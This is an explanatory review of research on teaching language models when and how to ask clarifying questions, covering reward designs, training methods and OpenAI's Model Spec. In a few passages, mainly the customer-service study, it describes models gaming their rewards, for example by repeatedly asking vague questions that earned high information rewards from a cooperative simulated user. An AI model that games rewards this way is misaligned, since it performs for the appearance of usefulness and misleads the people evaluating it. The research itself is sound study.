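The model could choose whether to ask only in the last two rows. Double-turn labels raised Llama 2's clarification rate from 12% to 56%, so preference labels can change the rate a great deal. But each question this model asked added only about 6 points of F1 over answering directly, while the best model that always asked gained about 12 points per question. If a question has to add more than 10 points to be worth asking, always asking would have been marginally worthwhile, and the selective model would have done better to answer everything directly.

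The selective model was also not very good at choosing when to ask. Zhang and colleagues report a 3% improvement over existing methods in the accuracy of its decisions. With Llama 2, its decisions matched the human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate and 59.0% for a separate model trained only for that decision. Always asking would have matched the labels 59.8% of the time, since 1,172 of the 1,960 questions were ambiguous.

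However, the goal was not to match human labels, and the selective model slightly beat that separate model on F1, 24.3 to 23.9. It also did better on a measure that counts a direct answer as the right choice only if the question was clear and the model could answer it correctly, scoring 61.9% against 57.7% for the separate model and 60.1% for a prompted one. But always asking would apparently have scored about 90% on this measure, because Llama 2 could correctly answer so few of the clear questions.

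The best training method helped Llama 2 more on questions with only one answer on record than on ambiguous ones, which is surprising because asking should help little when there is nothing to disambiguate. It raised the model's score over answering directly by 12.9 points on the single-answer questions and 11.4 points on the ambiguous ones. Gemma showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help models recover the right answer in general.

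I doubt much of this would carry over to real users, because the simulated user could see the intended answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still give a strong hint. Someone who doesn't know who wrote a song can't add that the writer was a Canadian woman born in the 1940s. The simulated users that produced the training labels could also see the answer, so the labels may have favoured questions that draw out such hints.

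### Three other ways to reward a question

Other researchers also judge a question by what follows it, but they reward different things and restrain asking in different ways.

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) had a model question a simulated person with hidden tastes before helping with an everyday task. A stronger model that could see those tastes wrote an ideal response. They kept the questions whose answers made this response most probable, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. After two rounds, a judge preferred the new model's responses to the original's on 72% of tasks. Every task involved hidden tastes and asking carried no penalty, so the model had little chance to learn when not to ask. The researchers also trained it on final responses to keep it from forgetting how to answer.

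Zhang and colleagues also tried ranking questions by how probable they made the right answers, instead of by whether the model gave those answers. This did worse with all three models, though by only 0.6 points with Llama 3. A question can make the right answer more probable without making it the model's first choice, which is the only one the user sees.

Action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), from *Learning to Clarify* by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), pairs a reply that asks with one that answers. Labels in the training data mark which was right at that point in the conversation. A question about a clear request is therefore rejected, which restrains over-asking more directly than a tie rule. If the model chooses correctly between asking and answering, the method also simulates the rest of the conversation and checks the final result, so a well-timed but useless question can also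 be rejected. The weakness is that the labels determine when to ask, regardless of the model's own knowledge.

*CollabLLM*, by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), looks further ahead by simulating several continuations of a conversation after each possible reply and averaging their scores. Each score combines how well the task turned out with a language model's rating of how well the assistant engaged the user, minus a penalty for length. The penalty discourages long series of questions but barely affects the score for a single short one, and the engagement rating may encourage unnecessary questions. Still, this method has better evidence from real people than the others. In a study with 201 participants, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4%, so its questions apparently saved more time than they took.

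Herlihy and colleagues changed the model's instructions without retraining it. One version always told the model to clarify when appropriate, and another learned from past conversations which instruction to give at each turn. In simulated recommendation tasks, both improved results for incomplete requests, but the advantage shrank as requests became more complete. Changing the instructions is a simple fix for developers who can't retrain the model.

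### Why people's questions are a weak guide

*Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (Testoni and Fernández, 2024) examined a simpler approach, which is to train a model on conversations in which people ask each other good questions. It used a task in which one person describes a picture and another reconstructs it. The points at which people asked for clarification didn't match the points at which a model was uncertain, and the model did the task better when its own uncertainty triggered the questions.

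People ask questions to fill gaps in their own knowledge. A model that copies those questions may ask for information it already has, and may not ask about things that were clear to the person but that it can't work out. People also hold back some questions, for example to avoid seeming slow, and a transcript doesn't record those.

Zhang and colleagues built two equal-sized sets of example questions, one from the different answers that human annotators had listed and the other from the different answers that Llama 2 gave when sampled repeatedly. After the same preference training, Llama 2 scored 28.3 with the examples based on its own disagreements and 25.9 with those based on people's. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 (1.5 points) and Gemma (0.6 points), which were learning from Llama 2's uncertainty rather than their own. Every model did best with both sets together, so the human examples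 still helped, though perhaps only by adding more data.

### What OpenAI tells its models about asking

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec has long mentioned clarifying questions without saying exactly when to ask them. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an early 2025 version told models to state their assumptions and ask "when appropriate". That rule was a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, which a model may set aside based on context alone.

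OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October version, is a little more specific. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, a model should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask "as appropriate". This is close to the condition for a positive value of information, which is that an answer is worth having only if it could change what the model does. The spec doesn't explain how to weigh a small chance of deleting the wrong files against the annoyance of a question.

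OpenAI released a newer version of its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent among five central values and requires models to go beyond interpreting specific instructions. According to Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model facing an ambiguous question should cover the possible readings if it can, and should seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. For most actions, such as booking a flight, only the advice to seek clarification or offer a safer alternative is useful.

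The new version also asks models to check with users who might regret a request on reflection, such as one to send an angry email. This differs from asking a clarifying question because the model already knows what the user wants at that moment. OpenAI's reason is that a model shouldn't treat its prediction of what someone would decide as a decision they have made. The same reasoning counts against guessing silently when a request is ambiguous.

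Mowshowitz notes one change that might make agents stop less often. Users can now override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which they couldn't do before. Someone who wants an agent to work through the night without interruption could override it to accept more risk, though Mowshowitz also reports an assessment that the change makes no practical difference.

None of this wording includes a threshold for asking or a penalty for asking, so its effect depends on how OpenAI turns it into training. An annotator who sees only that one reply still has the same difficulty judging whether a question was needed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec and is testing new training methods to teach the values behind it.

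## Reinforcement learning with explicit rewards for asking

Developers can also teach a model when to ask through *reinforcement learning*, without relying on preference labels. A program gives each of the model's attempts a numerical reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Developers can write a bonus or a penalty for asking directly into that reward. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) did this with CIGAsk, a method they released in September.

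### Three rewards

The main test of CIGAsk uses PACIFIC, a collection of questions about companies' financial tables. In one example, a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", but the table gives one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model can ask up to three questions before it answers, and GPT-4o simulates a user who has a particular year in mind.

The total reward for an attempt is

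reward = F1 of the answer + 0.3 × information gain of each question + bonus

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the answer's words match the right answer. The information gain of a question is

log P(right answer, with the user's reply) − log P(right answer, without it)

using natural logarithms. Both probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, which stays the same throughout training. If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is 1.10 and adds 0.33 to the reward. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, so one question can add at most 0.6 and subtract at most 0.15.

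The bonus depends on whether annotators labelled the request ambiguous.

| | Ambiguous request | Clear request |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks at least once | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model doesn't ask | −0.3 | 0 |

If the model guesses the year without asking and is right half the time, it earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on average. Asking "Which period are you asking about?" and then answering correctly earns 1 + 0.33 + 0.3 = 1.63. In the paper's example, an untrained model instead asks, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model answers incorrectly. If it guessed correctly half the time after such a question, it would still earn 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 on average, four times as much as for guessing without asking.

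### When the bonus favours asking

Let a be the probability that a request is ambiguous. The average bonus is 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) = 0.6a − 0.3 for asking and −0.3a for not asking. Asking therefore earns the higher average bonus when a is above 1/3. Multiplying every bonus and penalty by the same positive factor doesn't change this threshold. A bonus of +0.3 for answering clear requests directly would raise it to 1/2, but Li and colleagues give a positive bonus only for questions about ambiguous requests.

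A model that can't tell ambiguous requests from clear ones does best by always asking or never asking, depending on its training data. The table shows the average bonus for three datasets that Li and colleagues used.

| Training data | Share ambiguous | Always asking | Never asking | Asking only when ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC, financial tables | 16% | −0.204 | −0.048 | +0.048 |
| AbgCoQA, questions about passages | 22% | −0.168 | −0.066 | +0.066 |
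| AmbigNQ, general questions | 79% | +0.174 | −0.237 | +0.237 |

On AmbigNQ, a model that always asks gets almost as much reward as one that asks only when it should, so the bonus gives the model little incentive to learn when to ask. A deployed assistant may also receive a very different mix of requests from the one in its training data.

The threshold of one in three applies to the average reward, and the training method can shift it. CIGAsk uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which a model makes several attempts at the same request, five in this case. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. If all five answers are equally good, dividing by the spread makes the gap of 0.6 between asking and not asking on an ambiguous request count the same as the gap of 0.3 on a clear one, which raises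 the threshold to one in two.

### What each reward contributed

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, to imitate about 1,300 example conversations with clarifying questions. After this supervised training, the model never asked anything in the test. The other rows show the same model after reinforcement learning with different rewards.

| Rewards | F1 | F1 when the model asked | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests |
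|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Answer quality | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer quality and information | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer quality and bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| All three, without a frozen copy | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

The bonus had by far the largest effect on how often the model asked. The information reward can't change this rate much, because the software scales it separately, over only the questions in each group. As a result, the total reward for better questions equals the total penalty for worse ones. The information reward's effect on usefulness was clearest in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Without this reward, that model asked about as often, but almost all its answers after asking were wrong.

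Dropping the bonus also made about twice as many questions fail, usually because the model wrote the user's reply itself or restated the request without asking anything.

Without the frozen copy, the model would score its own questions while it is being trained. When Li and colleagues scored with the current model, the result was worse than with no information reward.

These comparisons come from single training runs, and some of the differences look like chance. Adding the information reward to answer quality raised F1 by 0.053, though the model asked questions on only about 1.4% more of the requests. Even if every extra question had corrected a wrong answer, F1 would have risen by only 0.014. Varying the size of the bonus also gave odd results. F1 was 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1 (lower than with no bonus), 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5.

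With all three rewards, the model asked a question on about 36% of requests. About six in ten of those requests were clear, because clear requests are so common in PACIFIC. Compared with training on answer quality alone, F1 rose by about 0.36 for each extra request on which the model asked, well above the 0.1 that the flight example subtracts for a question. Better direct answers may explain some of that rise.

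The same method made Gemma 2 9B, another small open model, much more selective. It asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. The Qwen model asked on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two ordinary trivia and search sets that it hadn't trained on. Training on AmbigNQ raised the share of exactly correct answers from 10.9% to 51.1%, but the main results don't give the clarification rate for AmbigNQ, so the model may have learned to ask every time.

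### Value, information and cost in the reward

F1 is the part of CIGAsk's reward that corresponds to the value of information (VoI). Within a group of attempts at one request, the average F1 of those that asked minus the average F1 of those that answered directly estimates the value of asking. The information reward is the information gain from a single reply. Its average over possible replies and right answers, weighted by a well-calibrated model's probabilities, equals the expected information gain (EIG) about the answer. This average is zero when every reading of the request has the same answer.

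CIGAsk penalises questions only when the request is clear, and rewards them when it is ambiguous. Asking about an ambiguous request can therefore earn a higher reward than answering directly, even if it lowers F1 by almost 0.6. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) describes a more conservative reward, which gives credit for the conversation only if the final answer is correct.

Four other studies combine value, information and the penalty for asking differently. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the penalty in the prompt. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (June 2026) uses information as the only reward for a model that helps customer-service agents. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, October 2026) rewards an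 image assistant for recovering details missing from a request. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, November 2026) studies a shopping assistant that has to work out which product a customer means.

| Study | Value of information | Information gain | Question cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | F1 of the answer | rise in log probability of the right answer | 0.3, on clear requests only |
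| Cost in the prompt | F1 of the answer | – | adjustable, per question |
| Customer service | – | rise in log probability of the user's goal | – |
| Image assistant | share of hidden details recovered | – | none, but a limit on questions |
| Shopping assistant | +1 for the right product, −1 for a wrong one | – | 0.1 per question |

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's reward is the closest to the rule in the flight example. A right answer earns 2 more than a wrong one, and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1, so a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points.

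### A question cost that users can change

Someone who is driving may prefer a short question to a long answer, while someone at a desk may prefer a list of possibilities. CIGAsk builds one attitude to asking into the model. Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B to read the costs from its prompt and adjust its behaviour, with the reward

F1 − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

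Training used α values of 0, 2 and 20. F1 here runs from 0 to 100, so these correspond to 0, 0.02 and 0.2 on the scale of the flight example. When a user asks how many basketball championships Louisville has won, the model can answer for either the men's or women's team, give both figures, or ask which team the user means. Asking is best if it raises expected F1 by more than α. Giving both figures is best if it raises expected F1 by more than β times the number of extra words.

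For each question and pair of penalties, the researchers sampled many conversations and found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all readings of the question. They then trained the model on the best conversations that followed this sequence. Averaging over readings keeps the model from learning to guess just because one guess happened to be right.

The table shows how often the trained model asked for clarification on AmbigQA questions as the penalty for asking rose, compared with two Gemini models that had only instructions.

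| Question cost α | Trained Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often when the penalty for asking was higher. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, but it listed several answers so often that its average reward on ambiguous questions was negative. Its answers were more accurate than the trained model's, so its problem was choosing when to ask or list. The trained model adjusted smoothly to penalties it hadn't seen in training.

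The model was less reliable on individual questions. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was best, it made the right change in 45% of cases on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. The benefit on AmbigQA was also modest. On ambiguous questions, the average reward was 6.6, compared with 3.6 for the same model trained to answer directly. On clear questions, the averages were 31.4 and 31.0.

Li and colleagues report that CIGAsk beats this policy on PACIFIC, with an F1 of 0.774 against 0.726 when both use Gemma 2 9B. But the 0.726 comes from a test set in which half the requests were ambiguous, compared with only 16% in CIGAsk's test. Reweighting Berant and colleagues' results to match CIGAsk's mix gives about 0.773, which nearly eliminates the difference. CIGAsk was more selective about when to ask, but Berant and colleagues' clarification rates are averages that include settings in which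 questions were meant to be rare.

The developer still has to choose α. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring it from a user's feedback, which they leave to future work.

### Never asking, and stopping after one question

Reinforcement learning can reward a question only if the model asks it during training. Suppose the model answers directly in all five of CIGAsk's attempts at an ambiguous request. The 0.3 penalty lowers each attempt's reward and the group's average equally, so it cancels out and doesn't train the model to ask. This makes it hard to teach a model to ask if it almost never does. In the CIGAsk experiments, rewarding answer quality alone raised the clarification rate on ambiguous requests from zero to only 8.7%, even though questions carried no penalty.

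Before reinforcement learning, by contrast, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's model imitated an ideal questioner on tens of thousands of examples and learned to ask about every ambiguous request and no clear ones. In one of their shopping conversations, a customer asks, "How highly rated is that one?" when seven tops fit the description. The model sees a list of the possible products and can ask up to three questions about details such as brand, price or position, which a scripted customer always answers truthfully.

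The test had 2,483 requests. Of these, 1,701 needed no questions, 550 needed one and 184 needed two. The remaining 48 needed three or more, or were impossible to settle. The next table compares ways of training Qwen2.5-7B. "Right number" means the assistant asked exactly as many questions as the ideal questioner.

| Method | Average reward | Right number, one needed | Right number, two needed | Right number, other 48 |
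|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.486 | 16% | 5% | 6% |
| Never asking | 0.584 | – | – | – |
| Asking once every time | 0.684 | – | – | – |
| Imitation only | 0.938 | 98% | 89% | 67% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 0.926 | 99% | 70% | 35% |
| Imitation, then ArCHer | 0.918 | 99% | 65% | 34% |
| Imitation, then BACE | 0.940 | 98% | 85% | 83% |

The untrained model did worse than one that never asked questions. On a smaller development set, most of its first questions were offers, such as to add an item to the customer's cart. Only six of 368 asked which product the customer meant.

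GRPO and ArCHer, a method that also estimates the value of each reply, left the model worse at asking follow-up questions. In one of the five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end, it answered after one question on 84% of the requests that needed more. In the paper's example of this error, a customer wants one of eight jackets. After two questions narrow the choice to two jackets, the model picks the wrong one instead of asking whether the customer's jacket is on the top or bottom half of the display.

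Two features of the training help explain this. Only about 9% of the training conversations needed more than one question, so a model could stop asking second questions without losing much reward. The run that did so still scored 0.881. GRPO also gives every step in a conversation the same credit, so when a conversation leads to the right product, training reinforces its useful and redundant questions equally.

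The results may be even less stable than they appear in the table. Averages for the development set imply that one GRPO run never asked a question on that set. This is hard to reconcile with the test results, where every run asked about all the ambiguous requests.

BACE, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, protects the wording of questions by leaving the imitation-trained model unchanged. That model writes one possible question and answer, and reinforcement learning trains only a small add-on that chooses between them. In more than 99% of cases, the add-on followed the simple rule of asking while more than one product remained. Each training run took 18 to 19 hours on one processor, and the reward was practically the same as with imitation alone.

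In shorter BACE runs, the assistant could lose even this rule. In one, it asked in 95% of ambiguous situations, then in 0%, 21%, 84%, 0%, 4% and 68% over successive rounds of training. The estimated values of asking and answering had become almost equal, so small changes reversed the decision.

Deciding whether to ask was also unusually easy in this task, because each clear request came with a list of only one product. The decision would be harder for an assistant that had to find the possible products itself.

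In Pranav M R and colleagues' experiment, the models also stopped too early, but for a different reason. They never had to decide when to stop during training. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. Qwen3-8B then had to ask one question for each hidden detail unless the simulated user ran out of patience first, and its reward was the share of hidden details in its final description. When later allowed to choose how many questions to ask, it asked fewer, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when the number was fixed.

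### Training with impatient users

Real people may give up before an assistant has asked everything, so Pranav M R and colleagues trained one version with users who did the same. If B is the maximum number of questions, the probability that the simulated user answers at most b of them is

P = (b/B)^1.5

On average, these users answer about two thirds of the questions. The researchers expected the model to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. The table shows the share of hidden details each version recovered.

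| Version | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% | – |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

Training more than doubled the share of details recovered from a patient user. The versions hardly differed when they asked no questions, so the improvement came from asking and using the replies, not from better guesses about the photographs. But training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient. One reason may be that the reward counted every detail equally, so the model had little reason to put important ones first.

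### Always asking, and fitting the simulated user

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* reports from early experiments that a model can also learn to keep asking if the simulated user makes it too easy. An agent used a company's software to help customers with orders and flight bookings, while a second model decided whether to ask the customer something. The reward for a question was the rise in the log probability of a written statement of the customer's goal, averaged over the statement's tokens, and not asking earned zero.

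The simulated customer was cooperative, so it revealed the next part of its goal when asked a vague question such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The model soon began asking vague questions over and over, which earned high rewards but didn't work in more complex situations. The researchers then trained the model with a stricter simulated customer, which answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked."

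In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey ones. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange earned a reward of −0.05, because the reply added no information. Asking how they wanted to pay earned 0.65, because the reply contained a gift card number that was part of the goal. As with the sales list, though, the amount of information doesn't reflect how much a mistake matters. Learning a long card number can raise the log probability more than learning a shoe size, even though getting either one wrong would spoil the order.

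With a small open model as the agent, the trained questioner raised the share of completed tasks from 15.4% to 17.8%. It asked an average of 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. Across five different agents, the average completion rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, or about 0.03 extra completed tasks per question. By the standard of the flight example, that gain is too small to justify asking. The samples were also small, with 115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks.

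Unlike CIGAsk, this method scored questions with the current model instead of a frozen copy. Its training remained stable, so a changing scorer doesn't always cause the damage that Li and colleagues found.

*InfoPO* (2026) describes a related risk for rewards that measure how much a user's reply changes the model's next action. A broad question may bring a long reply that changes the action a lot without supplying the missing detail. To check for this, the researchers compared broad questions with requests for specific details, such as an order number, accounting for reply length.

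A simulated user that gives wrong answers can have the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, its answers matched the user's intent in only one of the eight cases they checked. In one case, it said "research and development" when the user meant selling and administrative expenses. The model trained with this simulator asked questions on only 46% of ambiguous requests. Asking so rarely is reasonable when most answers are wrong, but not with a real user who knows which expense they meant. A 7-billion-parameter simulator got all eight cases right, and training with it worked almost as well as with GPT-4o.

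Pranav M R and colleagues provide the best evidence that training with simulated users can help real ones. In their study, 76 people looked at photographs, wrote requests for similar images and answered questions from the assistant until they chose to stop. They answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained model and 4.90 from the untrained one. The trained model's questions improved the image's similarity to the photograph nearly twice as much, and each round took 440 seconds instead of 534.

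The questions were about 21 words longer, however, and people read and wrote more in total, 267 words per round instead of 195. The training limited the number of questions but not their length, so the model had an incentive to fit more into each one. People may have stopped sooner because they had already said what mattered, as the researchers suggest, or because the longer questions were more tiring. People could also check the photograph for any detail the assistant asked about, whereas someone who wants a picture of a family at breakfast may not have decided what the table is made of.
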